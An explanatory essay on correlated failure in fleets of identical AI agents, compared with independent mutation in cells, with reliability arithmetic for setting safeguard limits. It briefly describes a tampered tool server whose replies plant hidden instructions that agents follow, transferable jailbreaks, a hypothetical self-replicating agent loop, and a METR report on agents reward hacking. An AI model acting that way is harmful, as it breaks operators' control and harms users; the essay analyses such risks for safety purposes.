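# Correlated failure in populations of identical AI agents, compared with independent mutation in cells

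## How a body of cells differs from a population of AI copies

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and AI agents, is essentially a file of numbers called weights. To serve many users at once, a company loads the same file on many machines and runs many copies of the model. Each copy has the same weights but its own task, its own context (the text it is working from) and sometimes its own memory. Some copies work as agents, which plan, use software tools and carry out many steps without a person approving each one. A failure in an agent can do real damage. Safeguards make such failures rare but don't rule them out. How rare they have to be depends on how many copies are running and whether the copies fail one at a time or together.

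An animal's body consists of billions or trillions of cells, nearly any one of which could in principle start a cancer. Biologists have studied how that risk grows with the number of cells since the 1970s, and their arithmetic is the natural place to start with AI copies. It assumes that cells fail independently of one another, which holds fairly well for cells but often poorly for AI copies.

### Peto's arithmetic

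The British epidemiologist Richard Peto described the puzzle in 1977 in *Epidemiology, multistage models, and short-term mutagenicity tests*. A man has about a thousand times as many cells as a mouse and lives at least thirty times as long. Yet the chances of carcinoma (cancer of the tissues that line the organs and skin) in the two species "are not vastly different" (quoted in Nunney 2012, *The real war on cancer*).

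To see why this is odd, suppose that a body has N cells and that each has a small probability p of turning cancerous over a lifetime. Any given cell stays healthy with probability 1 − p. If the cells are independent, the probability that all of them stay healthy is N such factors multiplied together, (1 − p)^N, and the probability that at least one turns cancerous is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

When Np is well below 1, this is very nearly Np, with an error of about (Np)²/2. At the same p, a body with a thousand times as many cells therefore has about a thousand times the risk. To keep the risk the same, its p must be about a thousand times smaller.

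A small animal with ten billion cells and a p of one in a trillion has a 1% risk. With ten trillion cells and the same p, Np is 10, so the shortcut no longer applies, and the full formula gives a risk above 99.99%. To bring the risk back to 1%, p would have to fall to one in a quadrillion. Nunney (2020), in *Resolving Peto's paradox*, got the same result from a fuller model, in which a 1% lifetime risk for a mouse became 100% at the size and lifespan of a human or a blue whale.

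A longer lifespan also raises the risk, because p grows with time. In the standard models, a cell lineage must collect several mutations, M, before it becomes a cancer. If they arrive at a steady rate, the chance of having them all grows roughly as the Mth power of the number of cell divisions. Peto asked whether human stem cells could really be a billion or a trillion times more "cancer proof" than those of mice. Multiplying a thousandfold difference in body size by a 30-fold difference in lifespan raised to the power M gives a little under a billion for M = 4 and a little under a trillion for M = 6.

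The same exponent also means that a cut in the mutation rate can offset a much larger increase in the number of cells. *Solutions to Peto's paradox revealed by mathematical modelling* (Caulin, Graham and colleagues, 2015) uses a model of the colon in which the p of each stem cell is (1 − (1 − u)^d)^k. Here u is the chance per division of losing one protection, d is the number of divisions, and k is the number of protections that must all be lost, which the paper sets at six. In this model, a human colon with about 120 million stem cells has a 2.5% risk of cancer by age 90, and a whale's colon with a thousand times as many would be certain to have cancer by age 80. Cutting the whale's mutation rate by a factor of 3.2 lowers its risk to the human level, because 3.2^6 is a little over a thousand. No single mechanism has to improve a thousandfold, provided the six losses are independent of each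 other, a condition that matters again when developers stack checks on AI copies.

Biologists dispute the comparative data. In *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) found more cancer in larger species. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) replied in *Paradoxical indeed* that the increase is modest compared with what Peto's reasoning predicts. The dispute does not affect the arithmetic, which is plain probability.

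### Where cells stop being independent

The cells of an animal's body are near-copies of one another. They all derive from a single fertilised egg, as Vincze and colleagues (2022) point out in *Cancer risk across mammals*, and they share its genome much as AI copies share weights. The damage they acquire later is roughly independent. A human cell copies six billion base pairs of DNA each time it divides and inevitably makes some mistakes, according to Tollis, Boddy and Maley (2017) in *Peto's Paradox*. Different cells make different mistakes. Peto gave luck an essential role here, remarking in a passage reproduced by Frank (2016) in *The nature of cancer research* that one can predict the probability that a cell in his own airways will start a fatal cancer, but not whether one actually will.

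The most instructive exception is retinoblastoma, an eye cancer of early childhood. In 1971 the geneticist Alfred Knudson proposed that the cancer requires two "hits", which later work identified as the loss of both copies of one gene in the same retinal cell. Most children start life with two working copies, but a child who inherits a broken one already has the first hit in every cell.

A rough calculation that ignores the growth of the retina illustrates the difference. Suppose there are three million retinal cells, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of losing each working copy of the gene. A child born with one broken copy would then develop three tumours on average. A child born with two good copies would develop three in a million on average, because each cell has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing both.

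Knudson counted tumours in carriers of the inherited mutation and compared the counts with a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent random events produce. He reported in a 1989 lecture, *The ninth Gordon Hamilton-Fairley memorial lecture. Hereditary cancers*, that the counts fitted well, with a mean of three tumours per carrier. (A mean of three leaves e^−3, or about 5%, of carriers with no tumour, and a few carriers do escape.) So among carriers, who all share the first hit, the second hits look independent. Among children in general, tumours do not look independent, because a tumour in one eye suggests that the child is a carrier and that the other eye is also at risk. A 2023 review, *Retinoblastoma*, notes that the inherited form often affects both eyes and the non-inherited form one. Peto's formula works for carriers and non-carriers separately, with a very different p for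 each group, but fails for the two groups mixed together.

Li-Fraumeni syndrome is a similar case, except that the shared weakness is in a safeguard. People with this condition inherit one defective copy of TP53, a gene that makes damaged cells destroy themselves. Tollis and colleagues put the lifetime risk of cancer for people with the syndrome at about 90%.

Cells can also share a mutation acquired after birth if they descend from the same mutated cell. Nunney notes that if one such cell grows into a patch of a hundred, every further mutation becomes a hundred times more likely to occur somewhere in the patch. He also cites a suggestion that sunlight does this to skin by killing some cells, after which mutated survivors multiply and the risk of skin cancer is higher many years later.

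Cells can also share an exposure, such as tobacco smoke in the airways. A smoker's excess risk of lung cancer grows with every year of smoking, then roughly levels off after quitting. Peto thought this showed that smoke speeds up the next-to-last step towards cancer. Frank finds that argument weak, because many other models fit the same data. On either view, smoke raises p for many cells at once.

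In all of these cases, however, the shared cause only makes cancer more likely. The remaining steps still happen in individual cells at different times, and no inherited mutation or exposure turns every cell in a lung cancerous in the same week. By contrast, nearly all the copies of an AI can fail at about the same time.

### What copies share and what varies

Copies of a model are closer to identical than cells ever are. In April 2024, when users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model was a static file, loaded by tens of thousands of identical servers, and that it never changed (quoted in Willison 2024). Digital copying has no equivalent of a miscopied base pair. A copy started today has the same weights as the first one, including their faults, so replacing it with a new copy does not fix those faults.

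Copies usually share more than weights. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model and two layers of software. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in, and the scaffold supplies tools and extra modules, such as memory. An operator who runs many copies for one purpose will normally give them all the same harness, scaffold and system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every task). A fault in any of these reaches every copy. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier report from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, gives the example of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's system prompt included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well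 substantiated, which Grok appeared to treat as an order to be politically incorrect.

The copies differ in their tasks, the text that has built up so far, and the contents of their memory. Even two copies with exactly the same input can act differently, because the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and the software deliberately picks one at random according to those probabilities.

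Let q(x) be the probability that the model fails on input x. All copies have the same q because they have the same weights, but they differ in their inputs and in the results of random sampling. The per-copy failure probability p is the average of q(x) over the inputs that copies receive, and very different models can have the same average. Suppose p is one in 10,000 and 10,000 copies are running.

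In one such model, q(x) is one in 10,000 whatever the input. Failures come only from random sampling, about one copy in the population fails, and Peto's formula applies unchanged, even if every copy is doing the same job. In another, the model always fails on one input in 10,000 and never on the rest. If the copies have unrelated inputs, about one of them still fails. If they all have the same input, they all fail once in 10,000 times, and otherwise none of them does. A test that tries each input once, on one copy, would measure the same p for both models.

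As in Knudson's result, the draws are independent once the shared part is fixed. The difference is how likely the shared part can make failure. An inherited retinoblastoma mutation leaves each retinal cell with perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of failure, whereas a bad enough input can raise q(x), the chance that a given copy fails, to 1.

Copies can also become different from one another. Reid and colleagues describe "context drift", in which an agent loses track of its instructions or wanders from its task as the text it is working from gets longer. Lasting memory can carry such changes from one task to the next, and a copy that receives further training is no longer strictly a copy, since its weights have changed. This drift makes copies more like cells with separate histories. Their failures should coincide less, but tests on a fresh copy are also a poorer guide to an old one. A new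 version of the model makes copies more alike, since it can replace the weights of the whole population at once, which no body can do with its genome. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* recommends re-testing every agent after such an update.

### What links the failures of copies

Anwar and colleagues wrote in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) that many deployed systems share the same learned components because training a large model is so expensive, and that this leaves them open to correlated failures. They pointed to jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training, which often work on several different models. They left open whether prompting each agent with a different "personality" would be enough to prevent such failures. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond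 and colleagues expected many agents to run on a small number of similar models and so to share failure modes, security holes and biases. The Gradient Institute, in its 2025 report, called the result "monoculture collapse" and stressed that it can undermine redundancy, because agents meant to catch each other's mistakes may all make the same one.

These accounts run together three things that can link failures, and it is worth separating them, because they call for different remedies.

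Copies can fail together because of a shared fault, a weakness that is present in every copy but causes a failure only when a copy encounters its trigger. The 2025 report imagines a bank's fraud detection system made of five agents, all variants of the same base model. Fraudsters find a phrase that the base model consistently misclassifies. All five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Agreement between such agents is weak evidence in less contrived settings too. In a forecasting experiment in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

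Copies that share a fault fail together only if they meet its trigger at the same time. Copies working on unrelated tasks meet it at different times, so their failures look like isolated accidents until someone compares them. The failures coincide when the copies share a situation that triggers the fault, such as a news event they all respond to or a tool that starts returning bad data. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that agents of the same kind can react in step to common information. Reid and colleagues describe a scenario in which agents at dozens of organisations, with no dealings between them, all use one community-run server of tools. An attacker tampers with a tool so that its replies contain hidden instructions, and within hours agents at all of those organisations are following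 the instructions.

A shared situation, like smoking, raises the risk for everything exposed to it, and it can make even quite different models fail if they all trust the same false data. The worst case is when every copy has the same fault and a situation triggers it everywhere. This produces a common-cause failure, where one cause makes many or all copies fail in the same period. The trigger can arise by chance, but someone who discovers it can also send it to every copy within reach on the same afternoon, and cells face no attacker that works this way.

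Failures can also spread, when the failure of one copy causes the failure of another. The Gradient Institute's 2025 report distinguishes this kind of influence, which happens as agents interact, from monoculture, which is a property of how someone specified the system. In its example, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory around them, and a logistics agent books the lorries. Only the forecasting agent made a mistake of its own, and the others accepted its output.

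Spread also suggested the comparison with cancer, at least in *Unaligned stable loops emerge at scale*, an online forum post. The post describes a hypothetical model that behaves as intended 99.999% of the time and runs in loops, with each output serving as the next input. One run in 100,000 goes wrong, and one in 100,000 of those failures persists through later passes. That is one run in ten billion, so at ten billion runs a day the post estimates about 300 such loops a year. Eventually, in this scenario, one of them uses its access to other software to start new loops with the same prompt. A commenter called this "AGI cancer" and thought it would use up the computing budget of whoever was paying and then stop. Another replied that such a system might deliberately adjust how it multiplies, which a cancer cannot do.

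The post's figures are made up, but its reasoning up to the 300 loops follows Peto's, with a tiny p, an enormous N, and independent trials. The last step differs because once a loop can start others, Np counts only the first cases. A tumour grows by the division of its own cells, whereas a failed copy could also pass its bad output to healthy copies already running. Because all the copies have the same weights, text that keeps one copy failing has a good chance of doing the same to the next.

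## Working out the safeguard strength that a given number of copies needs

The safeguard strength each copy needs depends on how many copies are running, what links their failures, and, most of all, which event the operator wants to prevent. That event could be a single failure anywhere in the population, at least K copies failing on the same day, or every copy failing at once. The same population can be far too dangerous by one of these criteria and much safer than necessary by another.

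### Choosing the event to prevent

One malignant cell can kill a body because it can multiply. One failed copy is comparably serious if it can do lasting harm on its own. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that provides working instructions for making chlorine gas, and remarks that with stakes this high "even a single failure can be catastrophic". Refusals elsewhere don't take the instructions back. Another example is an agent that deletes a company's only backup. Agents' failures are more often of this kind than chatbots' because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, they can do harm before anyone can intervene.

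Other harms occur only when many agents fail. One trading agent that sells in a panic costs its owner money, but ten thousand selling in the same minute could move the market. Insurers call this pattern accumulation risk. An insurer can pay scattered claims out of premiums, but the same number of claims in one week could ruin it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, includes the case in which a shared weakness disrupts every agent within a short period.

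In such cases K is the number of failures that somebody can absorb. It may stay fixed as N grows, for instance if a company's staff can repair 20 botched jobs a day. Or it may grow in proportion to N, as with a support service that copes until a tenth of its copies are down.

When a single working copy would prevent the harm, failure should be defined as the failure of all copies. If five copies check the same payment and any one of them can stop it, a fraud gets through only if all five miss it.

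The accepted risk ε and the per-copy failure probability p also have to cover the same period. A 1% risk per year, shared among 10,000 independent copies, allows each copy less than a three-in-a-billion chance of failing per day.

A fixed ε for the whole population is the stricter choice, because p must then fall as N grows, whereas an ε proportional to N would let p stay constant. The argument for letting ε grow is that a million copies do a thousand times as much useful work as a thousand copies. Regulators rarely reason this way, and an example in TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter on engineering risk, shows why. A car has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault, which a buyer may well accept. A thousand such cars would cause one death every hundred years on average, but ten million would cause a hundred a year, and the public might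 find that intolerable although no driver's own risk had changed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) raises the same possibility for a bank's AI agents, each of which may look acceptable while together they exceed the risk the bank is prepared to run.

### Independent copies

For independent copies, Peto's formula puts the chance that nothing fails at (1 − p)^N, which has to be at least 1 − ε. Taking the Nth root of both sides and rearranging gives

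p ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/N),

which for small ε is very nearly ε/N. With ε at 1%, each copy may fail with a probability of about 10^−5 in a population of 1,000, and about 10^−8 in a population of a million.

Real copies have different jobs and so different chances of failing. Jones and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the copies' separate chances of not failing, so that the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). When the chances of failing are small, this is close to their sum. The operator therefore has to keep that sum to about ε, and a single copy with a 1% chance of failing would reach the limit by itself. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same formula one step earlier, to the chance that at least one of n incoming queries is riskier than some threshold.

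In the population of 10,000 copies with a p of 10^−4, the average number of failures, Np, is one. Linking the failures doesn't change this, because averages add up even when events aren't independent. If the copies fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a p of about 10^−6, and so safeguards a hundred times stronger.

The limit on p is looser if up to nine failures are acceptable. Independent rare failures follow a Poisson distribution, the same pattern Knudson found in the tumour counts of retinoblastoma carriers. When the average is about 4.1 failures, the chance of ten or more is 1%, so p can be as high as 4.1/N. This is about 400 times higher than the limit for preventing even a single failure, but it is still inversely proportional to N.

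The allowed p does not shrink as copies are added if K is a fixed share of the population. Suppose the chance that at least 1% of the copies fail must be no more than 1%. Then p can be 0.41% with 1,000 copies, 0.78% with 10,000 and 0.98% with a million. In a large independent population, the share that fails is usually very close to p, so p only has to stay a little below 1%. Preventing the failure of all copies hardly constrains p, since 1,000 independent copies would meet the same 1% limit even if each had a 99.5% chance of failing. An operator who assumed independence would conclude that total failure needs no safeguards, which is a good reason to check that assumption.

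Some limits on p are safe however the copies' failures are correlated. The average number of failures is always Np, so the probability of at least K failures cannot exceed Np/K, because otherwise those events alone would push the average above Np (Markov's inequality). Any p ≤ Kε/N is therefore safe. For a single failure this limit is ε/N, the same as the independent limit, so Peto's arithmetic may be stricter than necessary but is never too lenient. When the disaster takes many failures, assuming independence can make the limit far too lenient. For ten failures the safe limit is 0.1/N, about 40 times stricter than the independent limit, and for the failure of all copies it is ε.

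### Adding a common cause

The simplest way to drop the assumption is to add one event that makes every copy fail. Let it have probability c during the period, and let each copy also have a probability s of failing separately. Nothing fails only if the common cause stays away, with probability 1 − c, and every copy also avoids its own separate failure, with probability (1 − s)^N. Therefore

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − s)^N.

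To keep this within ε, s can be at most about (ε − c)/N, so the limit on s tightens as the population grows. The value of c only has to be smaller than ε, however many copies there are. If ε is 1% and c is 0.5%, s must be below 5 × 10^−6 for 1,000 copies and 5 × 10^−9 for a million. If c is 2%, no value of s is low enough, and reducing separate failures cannot meet the target until c falls below 1%.

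Testing one copy at a time measures only the total, p, which is roughly c + s. Reliability engineers have long had the same problem with redundant pumps, valves and control units. They usually handle it with the beta factor, the fraction of one component's failure rate that comes from events in which the whole group fails. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) describes this as still the default approach in safety standards such as IEC 61508. It gives generic values of about 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values where components share their design, surroundings or maintenance. Copies of one model share their design completely, so the equipment figures are at best a rough minimum for them.

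Even a beta factor of 1% greatly raises the chance that every copy fails together. In the population of 10,000, it would split a p of 10^−4 into a c of one in a million and an s of 9.9 × 10^−5. The chance that all 10,000 copies fail would rise from 10^−40,000 to one in a million. The chance of at least one failure would still be 63%, so an operator who watched only for isolated failures would notice no difference.

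Engineers have begun to apply the idea to language models. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) assessed three agents that read chemical hazard statements from web pages and voted on the answer. The agents ran on different models but had the same prompt and evidence, and probably overlapping training data, so the assessment included failures of all three from a shared cause. They had no measured value for the fraction of failures that are shared, so they tried values from 0 to 1. Anyone who sets limits for AI copies this way currently has much the same problem, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on correlated failures in deployed systems as limited.

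A common cause doesn't necessarily make every copy fail. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital control systems in nuclear plants, separates the cause of a failure from the coupling factor that lets the cause reach several components. For example, a poisoned tool reply is a cause, and the coupling factor is that many copies trust the same tool, so copies that don't use the tool are unaffected.

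Lagos and Ávila compare several models of shared failure. In the lethal-shock model, a shared event destroys every component. In the binomial failure rate model, a shared event gives each working component a fixed chance of failing, so it may destroy three components or thirty. Lagos and Ávila tuned the models so that any two components would fail together equally often in each, then applied them to systems of 30 components. When each component's failure had a 50% chance of coinciding with that of any given partner, the average number lost at the first failure ranged from about 2 under the lethal-shock model to 15 under the binomial model, a more than sevenfold difference.

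To set a limit on K failures, an operator needs to know how many components fail in each event as well as how often events occur. The alpha-factor model, which *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) sets out, gives the fraction of failure events in a group of k components that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on up to k. These fractions are hard to estimate because, as the paper notes, engineers generally know a lot about how often a single component fails and very little about how often several fail together.

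### When larger events must be rarer

So far the limit on c has been the same at every population size, because ε, the accepted probability of the event, has not depended on how many copies the event involves. Few people would accept the same probability for a large accident as for a small one. Someone who tolerates a 1% chance that one agent botches a payment will probably not tolerate a 1% chance that a million agents do.

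The standard tool for this in industrial safety is the frequency-severity curve, or FN curve, which shows how likely an accident with n or more deaths is. Regulators draw a line that the curve should stay below. *Safety Standards* gives the usual form of the line as C/n^a, where C is the tolerated probability of one or more deaths and a sets how steeply the line falls. An accident ten times as large must be ten times as rare if a is 1, which makes the line risk neutral, and a hundred times as rare if a is 2. The Dutch line for industrial sites uses a C of one in a thousand per year and an a of 2, so the limit is once in 100,000 years for accidents with ten or more deaths and once in ten million years for accidents with a hundred or more.

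Failures of copies can take the place of deaths. Suppose the tolerated probability is ε for one or more failures and ε/n^a for n or more. A common cause that takes the whole population produces N failures, so its limit is

c ≤ ε/N^a.

The limit on c now tightens with N as well, and for a above 1 it tightens faster than the limit on separate failures. With 10,000 copies and ε at 1%, c can be 10^−6 if a = 1 but only 10^−10 if a = 2. If the p of 10^−4 in the running example came entirely from a common cause, it would be one hundredth of a flat 1% limit, but 100 times the limit set by the risk-neutral line and a million times the limit set by the Dutch slope.

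At a = 1 the limit on c is ε/N, the same as Peto's limit on p for independent copies. The limits match because the average number of failures is at most ε whenever p is at most ε/N. By the averaging argument above, the chance of n or more failures is then at most ε/n for every n, however the copies are linked. A risk-neutral operator can therefore set p at ε/N without knowing the correlation, but an operator who prefers ten thousand separate accidents to one accident ten thousand times as large needs to know it.

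Safety engineers disagree about whether regulators should have that preference. The Dutch line includes it, on the ground that the public minds one accident with a thousand deaths more than a thousand accidents with one death each. The British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), assumed a slope of −1, which corresponds to a = 1. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document on major hazard sites, said that research had questioned explicit aversion to large accidents and told inspectors to use the average number of deaths instead.

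For AI copies, there is a practical reason to use a steeper line, apart from public feeling. Harm may grow faster than the number of failures, because the people who fix them can handle ten in a day but not ten thousand. If so, a line that is neutral about harm would have to be steeper than a = 1 when plotted against the number of failures.

### One hidden rate for all copies

Copies may fail independently, or a common cause may make them all fail. Between these extremes, a situation can make every copy somewhat more likely to fail, as when a confusing change to a website causes one copy in fifty to fail. The beta-binomial model covers these intermediate cases with one extra parameter.

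At the start of each period, the model randomly draws a hidden failure rate that applies to all copies. Each copy then fails or not, independently, at that rate. In a good period the rate is close to zero and few or no copies fail, but in a bad one it may be 2%, so about 200 copies in a population of 10,000 fail. The rate follows a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. The average rate is p = α/(α + β). The correlation between any two copies' failures is ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). It is high when the rate varies a lot from period to period and zero when the rate never varies.

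Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply this model to a language model's repeated attempts at the same problem. The hidden rate is the language model's chance of solving the problem, which is higher for easier problems. In the logs they examined, attempts at the same problem were nearly independent, and almost all the correlation came from differences between problems. They counted successes, but the same arithmetic applies to failures. If all copies face the same input x, the hidden rate is q(x), the language model's chance of failing on that input.

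When failures are rare and one copy has failed, the chance that a particular other copy also fails is about ρ + p. In the running example, even a ρ of 0.01 raises that chance from 0.01% to 1.01%, roughly a hundredfold increase.

Checking the copies one by one gives the chance of no failures. The first has a one-in-10,000 chance of having failed. If it is healthy, the period is slightly more likely to be a good one, so the next copy is slightly less likely to have failed. After i healthy copies, the chance that the next one has failed is α/(α + β + i), which here is 0.0099/(99 + i). This chance has halved by the hundredth copy and is about one in a million by the last of the 10,000. The chances add up to 0.046, which makes the probability of at least one failure about 4.5%. Since the average over all periods is still one failure, the periods with any failures average about 22.

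The following table compares four populations of 10,000 copies, all with a p of 10^−4.

| How failures are linked | At least 1 failure | At least 100 failures | All 10,000 fail | Average number when any fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 1.6 |
| Common cause, beta factor 1% | 63% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 1.6 |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.01 | 4.5% | 0.23% | effectively 0 | 22 |
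| Fully shared | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 10,000 |

Independent copies are the most dangerous population if one failure is a disaster and the safest if it takes a hundred. At that higher threshold, the moderately correlated population is the most dangerous, and it is 23 times as likely as the fully shared one to reach a hundred failures.

The fall in the first column holds generally. Bay and Yearick prove that whenever attempts share a varying hidden rate, the chance of at least one success is lower than it would be if the attempts were independent, and that it drops further the more the rate varies. When the events are failures, a lower chance is good, but the total number of failures is unchanged, so they are concentrated in fewer, worse periods.

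The two middle rows have the same p and almost the same pairwise correlation, since the beta factor and ρ nearly coincide for rare failures in the common-cause model. Yet the chance of at least one failure is 63% in one and 4.5% in the other, and only the common-cause population has any realistic chance of losing every copy. Even a perfectly measured pairwise correlation therefore does not determine these probabilities. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that the all-fail rate can differ between groups of models with identical error rates and pairwise correlations. Choosing a statistical model means making an assumption about how bad the bad periods get. The beta distribution is a convenient choice, but *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* describes alternatives, built on conditional probabilities, for failing storage nodes and defaulting loans.

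Bay and Yearick stress that the chance of at least one failure depends on the whole distribution of the hidden failure rate and needs its own calculation, separate from the effective number of copies. The effective number, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), is how many independent copies would give as precise an estimate of the average failure rate as N correlated copies. For 10,000 copies with a ρ of 0.01, it is 99. Putting 99 in place of N in Peto's formula gives a 1% chance of at least one failure, which is less than a quarter of the correct figure.

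If ρ stays fixed as the population grows, the limit on p for a single failure tightens very slowly, roughly with the logarithm of N. With ρ at 0.01 and ε at 1%, the limit is 4.2 × 10^−5 for 1,000 copies, 2.2 × 10^−5 for 10,000 and 1.1 × 10^−5 for a million. A thousandfold increase in the population therefore requires safeguards less than four times as strong, compared with a thousand times as strong for independent copies.

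### A shared fault that waits for its trigger

In the beta-binomial model chance sets a new hidden rate every period. A latent shared fault is different, because the model either has it or doesn't, and nobody may know which. Let f be the probability that the fault is present and t the probability that a given copy meets the trigger during the period. If the copies meet triggers independently,

P(at least one failure) = f[1 − (1 − t)^N].

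The expression in square brackets is Peto's formula, with the chance of meeting the trigger in place of the chance of cancer. The factor in front caps the result at f, because a population without the fault can't fail from it, however large the population is. Retinoblastoma has the same structure, because a child either carries the inherited mutation or doesn't, and among carriers the second hits occur independently.

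Suppose there is a 10% chance that the fault exists, and each copy has a one-in-100,000 chance per day of meeting the trigger. The probability of at least one failure on the first day is 0.1% for 1,000 copies, 0.95% for 10,000, 6.3% for 100,000 and 10% for a million, where it levels off. The per-copy failure probability, f times t, is one in a million in every case.

If the aim is to prevent even one failure, the operator can meet the limit at any population size by getting f below ε. Otherwise t has to fall as the population grows. With f at 10% and ε at 1%, t can be about 10^−4 for 1,000 copies and 10^−7 for a million. In principle, removing a fault is more useful to a large operator than adding filters that make its trigger rarer, because the filters need improving with every expansion.

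The levelling off at 10% does not limit the number of failures. If the fault is present, a million copies will have about ten failures on the first day. The overall chance of ten or more failures is 5.4%, compared with about one in nine million for independent copies with the same p. If the trigger reaches every copy at once, the fault becomes a common cause, and c equals f times the chance of such a broadcast.

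More copies also encounter the trigger sooner. On average, an existing fault takes a hundred days to appear among 1,000 copies and under two and a half hours among a million. This leaves less time to discover the problem by other means, but it also means that faults in a large population become visible quickly, and one repair can then reach every copy.

Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, calculated the effect of such repairs. Suppose that after each failure engineers have a probability r_fix of finding the fault and removing it from every copy, and that no copy runs in the meantime. The fault then causes 1/r_fix failures in total on average, regardless of the failure rate or the size of the fleet. Bishop's example is aircraft software with one dangerous fault, a 10% chance of a successful fix after each failure, and a one-in-a-thousand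 chance that a failure leads to an accident. Over the whole life of the fleet, the fault causes an average of ten failures and 0.01 accidents.

Fleet size matters again if the copies keep running while engineers work on the fix. In Bishop's example, with sales of ten units a month, a three-month delay roughly doubles the expected number of failures, from 10 to 21. Populations of AI copies are far larger, and at the trigger rate above, a week's delay would add an average of 0.07 failures with 1,000 copies and 70 with a million. As the population grows, an operator who relies on fixing faults after they appear therefore needs to detect them faster or be more ready to stop every copy.

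Bishop acknowledged that safety standards did not accept this kind of argument and that relying on it exposes early users to more risk than later ones. It also gives no protection where the first failure is itself the disaster, as with the chlorine gas instructions. For botched payments, it may be the most practical safeguard available.

### Which limits tighten as the population grows

The table below shows how each limit changes as N grows with ε fixed. It assumes that no failed copy causes others to fail, since spread needs a separate allowance. The last column applies a frequency-severity line with a = 1 or a = 2.

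| How failures are linked | At least one failure | At least K failures, K a fixed number | A fixed share of the copies, or all of them | Larger events must be rarer, as 1/n^a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | p tightens as 1/N | p tightens as 1/N, from a looser starting point | does not tighten | p tightens as 1/N |
| Common cause plus separate failures | s tightens as 1/N; c stays below ε | s tightens as 1/N; c stays below ε | does not tighten; c stays below ε | s tightens as 1/N; c tightens as 1/N^a |
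| Fully shared | does not tighten; p stays below ε | does not tighten; p stays below ε | does not tighten; p stays below ε | p tightens as 1/N^a |
| Beta-binomial with fixed ρ | p tightens slowly, about as 1/log N | p tightens slowly in large populations, about as 1/log N | does not tighten | p tightens as 1/N^a in large populations |
| Latent fault, separate triggers | t tightens as 1/N, unless f is below ε | t tightens as 1/N, unless f is below ε | does not tighten | t tightens as 1/N; if t is fixed, f tightens as 1/N^a in large populations |

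## Measuring how often copies fail together

Most of the limits in the last section depend on how strongly the copies' failures are correlated, which cannot be measured by testing one copy at a time. An operator has to run many copies on each of many inputs and see how the failures are distributed across the inputs.

### Estimating the correlation

Measuring correlated failure requires a definition of failure, and borderline cases can change the result. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the independent AI evaluator METR on agents that cheat at programming tasks, describes one. On one task, agents often wrote code to read answers that they wrongly assumed were accessible. METR counted this as cheating although there were no answers to read. Because the behaviour recurs on a single task, counting it raises the measured correlation as well as the failure rate.

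The definition must also specify whether the copies have to fail in the same way. If ten trading agents place ten different wrong orders, the errors may roughly cancel out, but if ten agents delete ten backups, the losses add up even if each agent did it by a different route.

The operator then samples inputs in the same proportions as in real use and runs, say, ten copies on each, with the same harness, prompts and sampling settings as in real use. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from running the same question again. The correlation depends on how much of the total variation comes from each.

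As before, q(x) is the chance that a copy fails on input x, and p is its average. Two copies with the same input both fail with probability q(x)², because they sample independently. Averaged over inputs, this exceeds p² by exactly the variance of q(x). Dividing that excess by p(1 − p), the variance of a single copy's result, gives the correlation:

ρ = Var(q) / [p(1 − p)].

So ρ is the share of all the variation that comes from differences between inputs. Statisticians call it the intraclass correlation.

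The following table gives invented results for two models. Ten copies of each model ran on each of ten inputs, and the entries show how many copies failed.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

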